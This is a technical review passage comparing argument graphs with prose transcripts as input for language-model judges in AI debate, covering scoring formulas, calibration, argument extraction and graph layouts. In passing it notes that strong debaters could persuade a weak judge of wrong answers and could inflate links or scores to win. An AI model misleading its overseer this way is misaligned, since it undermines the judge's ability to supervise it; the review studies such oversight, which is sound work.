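# Argument graphs versus prose transcripts for language-model debate judges

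## The two formats and how a judge's verdict is scored

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a third model, decides which answer is right. The judge usually reads a prose transcript of the debaters' speeches in the order they were made. Some researchers instead split the debate into separate arguments and record which arguments attack or support others. The result is an argument graph, which a judge can read once it is written out as text. Few experiments have changed only the format, so it is still unclear how much the format affects the verdict.

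### Why a weaker judge decides

Common methods for training a language model to behave well depend on people rating its answers, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions where raters no longer can. Two debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads everything and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the judge can be much less capable than the debaters.

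One of their examples is counting prime numbers. A debater states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie below half of it. If the total is false, the count for one of the two halves must be false, and the opponent points to that half. The debater splits it again, the opponent points again, and so on until a single number remains. The judge then only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues offered such cases as analogies and left it to experiments to test whether debates in ordinary language behave the same way.

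Weak models often replace human judges in debate experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used them to save money and time in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges as weak as a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate before 507 people and a range of less capable models. The results were better for the people than for most of the models.

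The details of what the judge reads vary between studies. In the standard set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the judge reads the question, two possible answers and three rounds of speeches, but not the private reasoning the debaters do before they speak. On reading-comprehension questions, only the debaters have the source article, so the judge depends on the passages they quote, which a tool checks against the article. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words. They also ran every debate in both speaking orders, because a speech's place in the transcript can bias the judge.

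The judge's task also differs between studies. The judge may choose between two answers or decide whether to accept a single one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a problem and defended its solution while a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. An argument graph with a single claim at the top fits that task directly. For a choice between two answers, a researcher has to make one of them the claim or build a graph for each.

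### From arguments to a number

The graphs come from formal argumentation, a branch of AI that studies how conflicting arguments settle a claim. A bipolar argumentation framework (BAF) consists of a set of arguments and the attack and support links between them. Each link runs from the attacking or supporting argument to its target. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account.

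The root claim is the claim in dispute. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) requires the graph to be a tree, in which every other argument has exactly one path to the root and no path runs in a circle. It counts an argument as pro if its path to the root contains an even number of attacks and as con if the number is odd, so an argument that attacks an objection to the root claim favours the root claim.

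A gradual semantics is a formula that turns base scores and links into a final strength for every argument. Systems built on language models most often use DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, set it out in two steps. The first step pools the strengths of several arguments into one number:

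F(s₁, …, sₖ) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the final strengths of the k arguments in the pool, and F is 0 if the pool is empty. Two supporting arguments with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 give F = 0.8. Further supporting arguments bring F closer to 1 but never above it.

For an argument x, let v⁻ be the pooled strength of its attackers, v⁺ the pooled strength of its supporters, τ(x) its base score and σ(x) its final strength. The second step is then:

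- σ(x) = τ(x), if v⁻ = v⁺
- σ(x) = τ(x) × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)), if v⁻ > v⁺
- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁺ > v⁻

If the attackers are stronger, x loses a share of its base score equal to the difference between the two pools. If the supporters are stronger, x gains that share of the distance between its base score and 1. The formula uses the final strengths of the attackers and supporters, so the calculation starts from the arguments that have none, which keep their base scores, and works towards the root.

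Take a dispute over whether a ship's captain knew of a leak:

| Argument | Text | Link | Base score | Final strength | Final strength without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | The captain knew of the leak. | root claim | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| a | The engineer reported it to the bridge that morning. | supports r | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| b | The captain was ashore all morning and heard nothing of it. | attacks r | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
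| c | The gangway log has the captain back on board at dawn. | attacks b | 0.7 | 0.70 | – |

Nothing attacks or supports a or c, so they stay at 0.6 and 0.7. Argument b has one attacker and no supporter, so it falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24. The root's supporter, a, is then stronger than its attacker, b, by 0.36, so the root rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. Without c, b stays at 0.8, which exceeds a's 0.6 by 0.2, and the root drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. If a strength above 0.5 means that the claim stands, removing c reverses the verdict, even though c doesn't directly concern what the captain knew.

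The verdict also depends on the root's base score. When that score and the cut-off are both 0.5, the verdict depends only on whether the pooled supporters outweigh the pooled attackers. With a root base score of 0.2, the same four arguments give 0.488, and the claim fails. The 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues fixes the root's base score at 0.5. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tests both that setting and one in which the root starts from the score a model gives the claim after reading the whole case. In the second version, the result depends partly on the model's overall opinion of the claim as well as on the arguments in the graph.

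Other formulas give other numbers. QuAD, which DF-QuAD revises, works out one score from the attackers and another from the supporters, and averages the two when an argument has both. This makes it jumpy. Suppose r had only one attacker, with strength 0.8: QuAD would put r at 0.10. Add a supporter with strength 0, a worthless one, and the averaging rule takes r to 0.30. DF-QuAD gives 0.10 both times, which is the sense of "discontinuity-free". A third formula, quadratic energy, adds strengths up instead of pooling them, and small differences between the two sides have little effect on it. For the captain's case the results are:

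| Formula | Root with c | Root without c |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| QuAD | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Removing c flips the verdict under all three, though only narrowly under quadratic energy (0.502 against 0.481). A final strength of 0.68 therefore can't be read directly as a 68% probability. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) also describes a quirk specific to DF-QuAD, in which a lone attacker or supporter with a score near 1 drives its target almost to 0 or 1, whatever the target's base score. The base scores usually come from a language model, so one overconfident score can decide the verdict.

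### The same debate as a transcript

As a transcript, the captain's case has four lines. One debater speaks lines 1, 2 and 4, and the opponent speaks line 3.

1. The captain knew of the leak.
2. The engineer reported it to the bridge that morning.
3. The captain was ashore all morning and heard nothing of it.
4. The gangway log has the captain back on board at dawn.

A judge who reads this transcript has to notice that line 4 answers line 3, and that line 2 still holds once line 3 is refuted. The transcript has no scores, so the judge also has to weigh the log against the alibi without help. But it includes details the graph leaves out, such as who spoke, in what order and how forcefully.

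The links are easy to find in four lines, but harder to find in a long debate where several arguments bear on one claim. Irving and colleagues expected little of this branching because, in their account, strong debaters follow a single path through the tree of everything the two sides could say. Each speech on that path answers the one before, so the order of the speeches already shows the structure, and a graph would add almost nothing. Debates between people do branch. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used graphs of online debates and of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, and every graph had at least one claim that two or more arguments attacked or supported. The first act of the play alone has 39 arguments.

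The example also shows that switching from a transcript to a graph can change two things at once. A BAF adds only the links, while a QBAF also adds somebody's opinion of how good each argument is. A judge given a QBAF might do better or worse because of those opinions rather than the structure.

### Three uses of a graph

Studies that join language models to argument graphs put the graph to different uses, and their results answer different questions.

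In some studies, a judge reads the graph as text. Han and colleagues tested two set-ups of this kind. In Text-Judge, a model received only the texts of a set of arguments. In Graph-Judge, a model received the same texts along with the links, scores for the arguments and links, and a starting score for the root claim. Comparing the two gives direct evidence on whether the format helps a judge, though any difference could come from the scores as well as the links.

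Other systems have no judge. A model writes or extracts the arguments and scores them, a formula such as DF-QuAD computes the strength of the root claim, and a cut-off turns that strength into a calculated verdict. Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system, ArgLLM, accepts a claim when its strength exceeds 0.5. Their 2026 system has two cut-offs and returns "uncertain" for strengths between them. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) applies the same idea to peer reviews. Sentences in a review support or attack aspects of the paper, such as its novelty or clarity, and those aspects support or attack its acceptance. A good result for such a system is evidence for the model and formula together, but it does not show that a model would judge better if it read the graph. In one hybrid method, tested by Han and colleagues, a formal rule marks which pieces of evidence survive attack, and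 a model then reads the marked evidence and decides.

Sanayei and colleagues used their graphs as an answer key. They deleted the links, listed the arguments in order as numbered lines of prose, and asked models to rank them from strongest to weakest. They then compared each ranking with the one QuAD produces from the full graph when every base score is 0.5. They chose QuAD partly because earlier research had found its principles close to human judgments of argument strength. In the captain's case, the key would rank r first (0.56), a and c tied (0.50), and b last (0.25). A model that matches this order has recovered the structure of the debate from prose, which is a skill a judge needs. But because QuAD measures argument strength rather than fact, the match is no evidence about whether the captain knew.

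### Scoring a verdict

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Freedman and colleagues tested their 2026 system on 1,746 real-world claims, of which 1,190 were false, 334 true and 222 uncertain. A judge that answered "false" every time would be 68% accurate. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three labels. The same judge would have a balanced accuracy of 33%.

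Elasky and colleagues had a similar worry, since a judge that reads only what an answer's author says tends to approve the answer. They therefore report macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right with the share of cases deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these values, so a judge cannot score well by repeating one verdict. Elasky and colleagues also note that when verdicts serve as training rewards, approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces bad reasoning, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

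None of these scores takes notice of how sure the judge was. Calibration does: among the verdicts a judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

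The sum runs over all bins, n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total number of verdicts. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) both use ten bins of equal width. The second paper applies the measure to models that mark students' answers.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

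Here cᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower is better for both measures, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose three judges each decide ten debates and get seven right:

| Judge's stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 every time | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
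| 0.9 on the seven right verdicts, 0.5 on the three wrong ones | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The judge that always answers 0.7 has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts to distrust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of calibration error, since a judge can bring the error close to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. The judge in the last row has the worst calibration error of the three but is plainly the most useful, because it reports low confidence when it is wrong, which also improves its Brier score. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), calibration error also changes with the number of bins and, where accuracy is high, makes a model that is always very confident look better than it is. A study that reports only calibration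 error therefore doesn't show whether a format helped the judge to know when it was wrong.

Both measures also assume that the confidence is a probability of being right, which is often only loosely true. Carro and colleagues asked judges for a number from 0, "not at all confident", to 100. A judge guessing between two statements might honestly answer 0, but would be right half the time, so the confidence used in the Brier score should be 0.5. When the verdict is calculated, the natural substitute for a stated confidence is the final strength of the root claim, and Freedman and colleagues present a strength of 0.75 as 75% confidence. The captain's 0.68, 0.59 and 0.50 show how much this figure depends on the choice of formula.

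### Truth labels and outcome labels

All these scores compare the verdict with a label, but the studies define a correct label differently. Some use truth labels. Kenton and colleagues took questions with known answers from existing test sets, and Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. Elasky and colleagues used software to check answers. A program had to pass its tests, and the answer to a visual puzzle had to match a hidden solution exactly.

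Others use outcome labels, which record who won. Han and colleagues' debate experiments cover 2,186 yes-or-no cases from six collections, all with outcome labels. The labels record whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online discussion, which side won a formal debate or gained more audience support, whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court, or what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. Sukpanichnant and colleagues likewise predict whether a paper was accepted, not whether it was sound.

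The kind of label changes what the root claim is about. In one case from Han and colleagues, the motion was that sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and the root claim was that the side in favour would gain more of the audience. One argument in the graph questioned whether emotional anecdotes could convert undecided voters, which is a good point about the audience but irrelevant to the motion. A court's ruling presumably follows the merits more closely than an audience's vote does, but in both cases the debate judge is predicting how other people decided.

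Suppose that in the captain's case the debater who spoke line 3 was the better speaker, and a room of listeners voted against the claim. If the captain did know, a judge who finds for r is right by the truth label and wrong by the outcome label. The choice of label matters most when testing whether a graph protects a judge from strong debaters. Kenton and colleagues separate a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks that debater's answer, from the judge's accuracy against known answers. If the win rate rose for debaters on the wrong side while accuracy fell, that would show that skilled debaters were persuading the judge of wrong answers. Outcome labels cannot show this, because the listeners whose vote became the label may have been persuaded by the same speech.

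## Turning a debate into a graph

The captain's case already came with its arguments, links and scores. In a real debate, somebody has to extract them from the speeches. This work, usually called argument mining, takes four steps: splitting the speeches into arguments, finding which pairs are linked, labelling each link as attack or support, and giving each argument a base score. Researchers mostly test argument mining on essays, medical abstracts, online discussions and political debates, so the error rates they report are only a rough guide to debates between models.

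### From speeches to links

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe a typical system. A GPT model lists only the claims and reasons in a text. It can then merge passages that make the same point and rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. Next it picks the main conclusion, finds which of the remaining arguments support or attack it, and repeats the process for each of those arguments.

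Failing to merge repeated arguments can change the outcome of a debate. For example, the debater who denies that the captain knew might repeat the alibi in a closing speech, and the extractor might record it as a new argument with the same base score of 0.8. The gangway log would still attack only the first version. Under DF-QuAD, the duplicate alone would lower the root's score from 0.68 to 0.38, and the claim would fail.

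Other systems classify each pair of arguments as attack, support or no link. If an argument can only respond to an earlier one, n arguments make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 6 pairs for the captain's case and 741 for the 39 arguments in the first act of *Twelve Angry Men*. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses European Parliament debates of up to 198 arguments, or 19,503 pairs.

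Some systems save work by checking only a shortlist of possible links. For each paragraph, *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) considers the neighbouring paragraphs and the six most similar in meaning. In a debate, though, the reply to an opening argument may come two speeches later and have little obvious similarity to it. If the shortlist leaves out that pair, the graph can't include the link between them.

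### Who builds the graph

The debaters could build the graph as they speak, by naming the argument that each new point answers. Nobody would then have to guess what they meant. But debaters want to win, and a debater gains by calling a weak aside an attack on the opponent's best argument, or by giving it a score of 1, so somebody else would have to check the links and set the scores.

A separate extraction model isn't arguing for either side, but it has to infer what the debaters meant. Larger models are better at this. Cunningham and colleagues had people label 481 pairs of arguments, then compared several models' labels with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human label for 74% of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 68% and Qwen3 30B for 64%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on other argument collections, matched only 21%.

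The judge could also draw the graph before deciding. Any improvement would then come from working through the debate's structure, since the judge would get no outside help. But the judge in AI debate is often a weak model, and these results suggest that a weak model would draw a poor graph. If a strong model draws it instead, the judge receives the strong model's reading of the debate along with the new format.

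### How accurate extraction is

Pirozelli and colleagues ran their system twice on two collections that people had already annotated. In one run it started from the raw text, and in the other it received the annotators' own list of arguments. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Texts | Splitting | Links, from raw text | Links, arguments given | Links with correct label, arguments given |
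|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 59.7 | 20.8 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| Student essays | 33.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 |

The 0.4 is so low in large part because the scoring rule counts an argument as found only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted a 60% overlap, the splitting score on the essays rose to about 82. Training also helps a model learn where annotators draw the boundaries. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same collection of essays and reached 87 under an exact-match rule. An argument that starts one word early would make little difference to a debate judge, so the scores from tests that supply the arguments are the better guide, though they are also low.

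In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tried using debate to label the links between arguments in student essays, again starting from arguments that were already identified. One model estimates how likely each of the three labels is for a pair of arguments. Two debaters then argue for the two most likely labels over two rounds, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides. The judge is told to choose "no link" unless one side grounds its case in the text.

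Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 13, and macro-F1 was 0.561. When the first model was already confident, a plausible objection from a debater could often lead the judge to reject a correct label. Debating only the 332 pairs on which the first model was least confident corrected 84 labels and made 48 wrong, and macro-F1 rose to 0.585. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 on its own. The 0.007 lead over Gemini is small and may not hold on other data, because Baba and Chudziak chose the confidence threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs.

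Cakar and Kristensson report a much better macro-F1 of 0.81, using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on very short texts. They too supplied the arguments, and they sampled unlinked pairs to make up only half of the test. In a full debate, a far higher share of pairs would be unlinked.

### Why finding links is harder than labelling them

In Pirozelli and colleagues' results, scores drop by about 5 points on the abstracts and 0.2 on the essays when the label must be correct as well as the link. Most of the errors therefore come from finding the links.

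One reason is the number of unlinked pairs, which *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021) describes as a common problem in the field. If the 39 arguments of *Twelve Angry Men* formed a tree, 38 of the 741 pairs would be linked. A model that wrongly linked 5% of the other 703 would add 35 false links, almost as many as the true ones.

Finding links is also a harder task than labeling them, because a model has to detect that one argument bears on another at all, which often depends on something nobody said. Labeling a link only requires classifying how the two arguments are related. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) tested models on broadcast debates, Reddit threads and conversations from a mystery game, and found that identifying the links was the main bottleneck. In the Reddit and mystery-game collections,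 about a quarter of the links joined passages at least three sentences apart.

Models classify arguments much more accurately when they are given the target claim in advance. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on a collection where every argument was either for or against a given claim. It was right 78.0% of the time on another collection, where a sentence could also be no argument. The two collections differ in other ways, so the extra option explains only part of the gap.

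Labelling looks easier than it is because most links are supports. In the collections of Bhargava and colleagues, only 13% to 29% of links were attacks, so a model that always answered "support" would score well. Baba and Chudziak's best method had an F1 of 0.63 for supports but only 0.43 for attacks, on a test with just 42 attacks. Labelling attacks poorly is a serious problem for AI debate, where the judge depends on one debater exposing the other's mistakes.

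Better models should reduce these errors, and stronger models than those tested are now available. But people disagree about links too. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, the annotators were experts in EU politics and agreed on 76.6% of the pairs, barely more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 74% accuracy. Some pairs may have no single correct label.

### Scores from probabilities

The simplest way to get a base score is to ask a model for one. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores barely separate strong arguments from weak ones. In a debate on a carbon tax, they averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

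Their alternative also uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. They average these over the words of an argument, given the debate so far, and rescale the averages so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. The base score is then:

base score = requested score × (1 + p − m)

Here p is the argument's predictability and m is the average predictability in the debate. Results above 1 count as 1. Over ten short debates, this increased the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.25.

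A wider spread doesn't make the scores more accurate, and Alfano and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings or known answers. Predictability is also an odd measure of strength, since the gangway log matters because nobody expected it. If it were the least predictable argument in a debate where m was 0.5, its base score would halve to 0.35. With the other scores unchanged, the root's score would drop from 0.68 to 0.54.

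The case for using probabilities is stronger for links. Alfano and colleagues take the model's probabilities for attack, support and no link, and subtract the two lower ones from the highest. Since the three add up to 1, a label with probability p gives a link strength of 2p − 1, and a link exists only if p is above 0.5. Han and colleagues use a version of DF-QuAD that multiplies each argument's strength by the strength of its link. In the captain's case, with the other links at full strength, the claim would then stand only if the model gave "c attacks b" a probability above about 0.68.

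Alfano and colleagues also looked for suspicious links, such as a speaker attacking their own argument. Such self-attacks made up 17.8% of attacks when they simply asked the model, and 7.2% when they used probabilities. Supports between different speakers fell from 14.9% to 1.1%. Yet both methods linked about four in five of all possible pairs when run on a 7-billion-parameter model. Annotators linked only a third of the pairs in Baba and Chudziak's essays, even though each pair came from a single paragraph.

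### How one error spreads

Suppose an extractor gets everything in the captain's case right except that it labels c's attack on b as support. The gangway log now strengthens the alibi it should refute, and b rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. That exceeds a's 0.6 by 0.34, so the root falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.33 and the verdict reverses. Other mistakes with the same link do less damage:

| What the extractor does with c | Strength of b | Root |
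|---|---|---|
| c attacks b (correct) | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| c supports b | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| c has no link | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| c supports r directly | 0.80 | 0.54 |

If a model labelled each of the six pairs with 74% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get the whole graph right only about one time in six. A formula carries any error through to the root, but a model that reads the graph might disregard a label that doesn't fit the statements, such as one that marks being on board at dawn as support for being ashore all morning.

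Missing attacks can also distort a long debate. Cunningham and colleagues built one graph from a full parliamentary debate and others from summaries of it, then calculated the strength of each proposal with DF-QuAD. One proposal about better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the full debate. The graph from Claude Haiku's summary kept three supporting arguments and one attack, and the proposal's strength rose to 0.89.

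Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), simple software reliably found circles, duplicates and links to arguments that don't exist, but it can't detect when an attack should be a support. A reviewing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, also caught nearly all the structural faults, but it wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct graphs. In some cases it mistook a point that blocks an argument for one that supports it, the mistake that reverses the captain's verdict.

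### What the graph loses and gains

Even a graph with perfect links leaves out information, such as the order of the speeches. Without that order, a judge can't tell that c came last in the captain's case and that the opponent never had a chance to answer it. In the graph, c looks the same as an argument that the opponent tried and failed to answer.

Concessions are also hard to represent in a graph. If a debater says "granted, the captain was ashore until dawn", marking this as support for b overstates the admission, and leaving out the link hides the admission. Bhargava and colleagues dropped the original annotations for agreeing, questioning and rephrasing to get graphs with only attack and support links. Tone can also disappear, so a sarcastic remark may enter the graph with its meaning reversed.

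Rewriting can remove hedges. In one text used by Pirozelli and colleagues, things "could be different" if a college put academic merit first, but in their graph, things "would be different". Rewriting also interferes with checking quoted evidence, because the tool that Kenton and colleagues used for this requires the exact words. An extractor can copy passages word for word instead, but then some will make little sense out of context.

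Generated graphs may also contain arguments that no debater made. Pirozelli and colleagues' system can add unstated premises. For a seven-sentence argument about which corridor some thieves took, it added five, four of which are slight variations on the claim that a well-trained guard would have been awake and seen the thieves. If all four supported the same claim with a strength of 0.5, DF-QuAD would combine them into a strength of 0.94. Han and colleagues go further and let models write the arguments from each speaker's point of view and add any reasons of their own. If a debater argued badly, the judge could then be assessing a better case than the one the debater made.

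### Testing the format or the extractor

A simple comparison of formats is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time with transcripts and 85% of the time with correct graphs, but only 30% of the time when an extraction error makes the graph favor the wrong answer. If one graph in five has such an error, the judge's accuracy with graphs is 74%. A researcher would conclude that graphs don't help, when in fact they helped and extraction errors cancelled the gain. A researcher could also credit the format with a gain that came from the extractor. If a strong model draws the graphs, a weak judge may improve because that model has already worked out which replies succeed.

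The cleanest test would use graphs that contain only what the debaters said, with links that people have checked. Where that is impractical, a researcher can give one group of judges the extracted arguments without the links, as Han and colleagues do with Text-Judge. Any effect of splitting, rewriting or adding arguments then applies to both groups. Errors in the links still put the judges who see the graph at a disadvantage, so the researcher also needs to measure the extractor's accuracy on a sample of the same debates.

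## How the layout of a graph in text affects a model's reasoning

A language model reads text from beginning to end, but an argument graph has no set order. Someone must therefore serialize the graph for the judge, which means choosing an order and a notation and writing it out as text. If the judge's accuracy depends heavily on those choices, a result reported for graphs in general may apply only to the layout tested.

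Almost all the evidence comes from experiments on general graph problems, where a model reads a graph as text and answers a question about it, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes. These experiments don't involve judging a debate or using a formula to calculate a verdict.

### One graph in four layouts

A list of links gives the arguments first and then one line for each link. For the captain's case, it could look like this:

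```
r: The captain knew of the leak.
a: The engineer reported it to the bridge that morning.
b: The captain was ashore all morning and heard nothing of it.
c: According to the gangway log, the captain was back on board at dawn.
```

(a, supports, r)
(b, attacks, r)
(c, attacks, b)
```

An adjacency list gathers the links under each argument. The four lines of text stay the same, and the links become:

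```
r: supported by a; attacked by b
a: no replies
b: attacked by c
c: no replies
```

JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, can nest each reply inside the argument it answers:

```
{"text": "The captain knew of the leak.",
 "supported_by": [
   {"text": "The engineer reported it to the bridge that morning."}],
 "attacked_by": [
   {"text": "The captain was ashore all morning and heard nothing of it.",
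    "attacked_by": [
      {"text": "The gangway log has the captain back on board at dawn."}]}]}
```

Plain sentences need no special notation:

> The claim is that the captain knew of the leak. One argument supports the claim: the engineer reported it to the bridge that morning. One argument attacks the claim: the captain was ashore all morning and heard nothing about it. One argument attacks the alibi: the gangway log shows the captain was back on board at dawn.

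The graph written as sentences adds little to the transcript except a target for each reply and the words "supports" and "attacks". A researcher who compares only JSON with a transcript is therefore testing the effect of brackets and quotation marks as well as the effect of links.

In any layout, each argument needs a name, which can be a letter, a number, a speaker's label such as "Pro 2" or a short description such as "the alibi". A speaker's label shows who made the argument, which the graph would otherwise leave out, and a description saves the judge from looking up letters. But a description is also someone's summary, and one like "the feeble alibi" would give the judge that person's opinion of the argument.

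The arguments and links can also be listed in any order. Four arguments can be ordered in 24 ways and three links in 6, so the list-of-links format alone has 144 versions that describe the same graph.

A layout can put the text of the arguments apart from the links or beside them. In the list of links, a judge has to look up b and c to understand the last line, whereas the nested JSON puts the log directly beneath the alibi. Nesting works neatly only when the graph is a tree. If the log also attacked a second argument, it would have to appear twice in the JSON, and a judge might count it twice.

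Finally, a link needs a clear direction. The arrow in "c → b" could mean that c attacks b or that b attacks c. If a model reads it backwards, nothing weakens the alibi, and DF-QuAD would give the root a strength of 0.40 instead of 0.68. An adjacency list also has to record each argument's attackers and supporters if it is to group the replies to a claim. In a tree, every argument except the root has exactly one target, so a list of what each argument attacks or supports has one link per line and is equivalent to a plain list of links.

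### Grouping related links

*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) tested nine ways of writing graphs as text on PaLM 62B, a Google model. The gap between the best and worst encodings ranged from 4.8 points, when the model had to count all the links, to 61.8 points, when it had to count the links of one node. The larger gap depended on the prompt. It was 16.0 points with a plain question and reached 61.8 only when the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to construct the graph first.

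Some of the largest differences come from whether a layout groups each node's neighbours together. PaLM correctly listed the nodes connected to a given node 19.8% of the time when the graph was written as a list of links, and 53.8% of the time when the neighbours were grouped. With a list of links, the model has to search every line for the node's name.

Smaller and newer models show a similar pattern. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate properties such as a graph's density, giving them the same information as adjacency lists and as lists of links. The two layouts worked almost equally well on the kinds of graph used in training, but on one new kind, estimates from adjacency lists explained 70% to 80% of the variation between graphs, compared with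 6% to 26% for lists of links. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports smaller errors with adjacency lists in most cases, although Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with a list of links under one prompting method.

Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphOmni*, combined seven graph formats with nine prompt styles and found that no format, including the adjacency list, was best for every task. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five commercial models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes. An adjacency matrix is a grid with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked, and GraphML lists every node and link in tags.

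| Task | Adjacency list | List of links | Adjacency matrix | GraphML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the nodes outwards from a starting node | 92.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| Find the shortest path | 96.2 | 91.6 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Detect a circular path | 72.1 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 91.3 |

The adjacency list is the best layout for tasks that involve moving from node to node, as a judge does when following replies. It is the worst for detecting circular paths, but a judge doesn't need to do this because a tree of arguments has none.

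*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska et al., 2026) tested six models on 49 graph tasks, varying the names, structure and notation separately. Switching from a list of links to an adjacency list reduced accuracy most when models had to count links, since a plain list has one entry per link. Models often did badly with adjacency matrices. The size of a matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes, so if the 39 arguments in the first act of *Twelve Angry Men* formed a tree, their matrix would have 1,521 cells for only 38 links.

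The best layout therefore depends on the question. A debate judge usually has to decide whether an argument survives its replies, which favours grouping the replies under the argument they answer.

### Names that carry information

Fatemi and colleagues also compared numbers with people's names as node labels. Numbers helped when the answer was itself a number. When the graph was described as a group of named friends, PaLM detected circular paths with 82.0% accuracy, against 71.6% for a numbered list of links. But 82% of the graphs contained such a path, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done just as well. The gain therefore does not prove that names made the graphs easier to read.

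Renaming nodes should not change any answer about a graph's structure, so it makes a useful test. Herbst and colleagues randomly renumbered the nodes of each graph ten times, sorting the links again each time to separate the effect of names from that of order. Accuracy fell more for G1, a model trained on graph problems, than for the Qwen model it came from. One cause was a training task that involves dividing the nodes into two groups. One group always had the lower numbers, so G1 could learn to split the nodes by number without examining the links.

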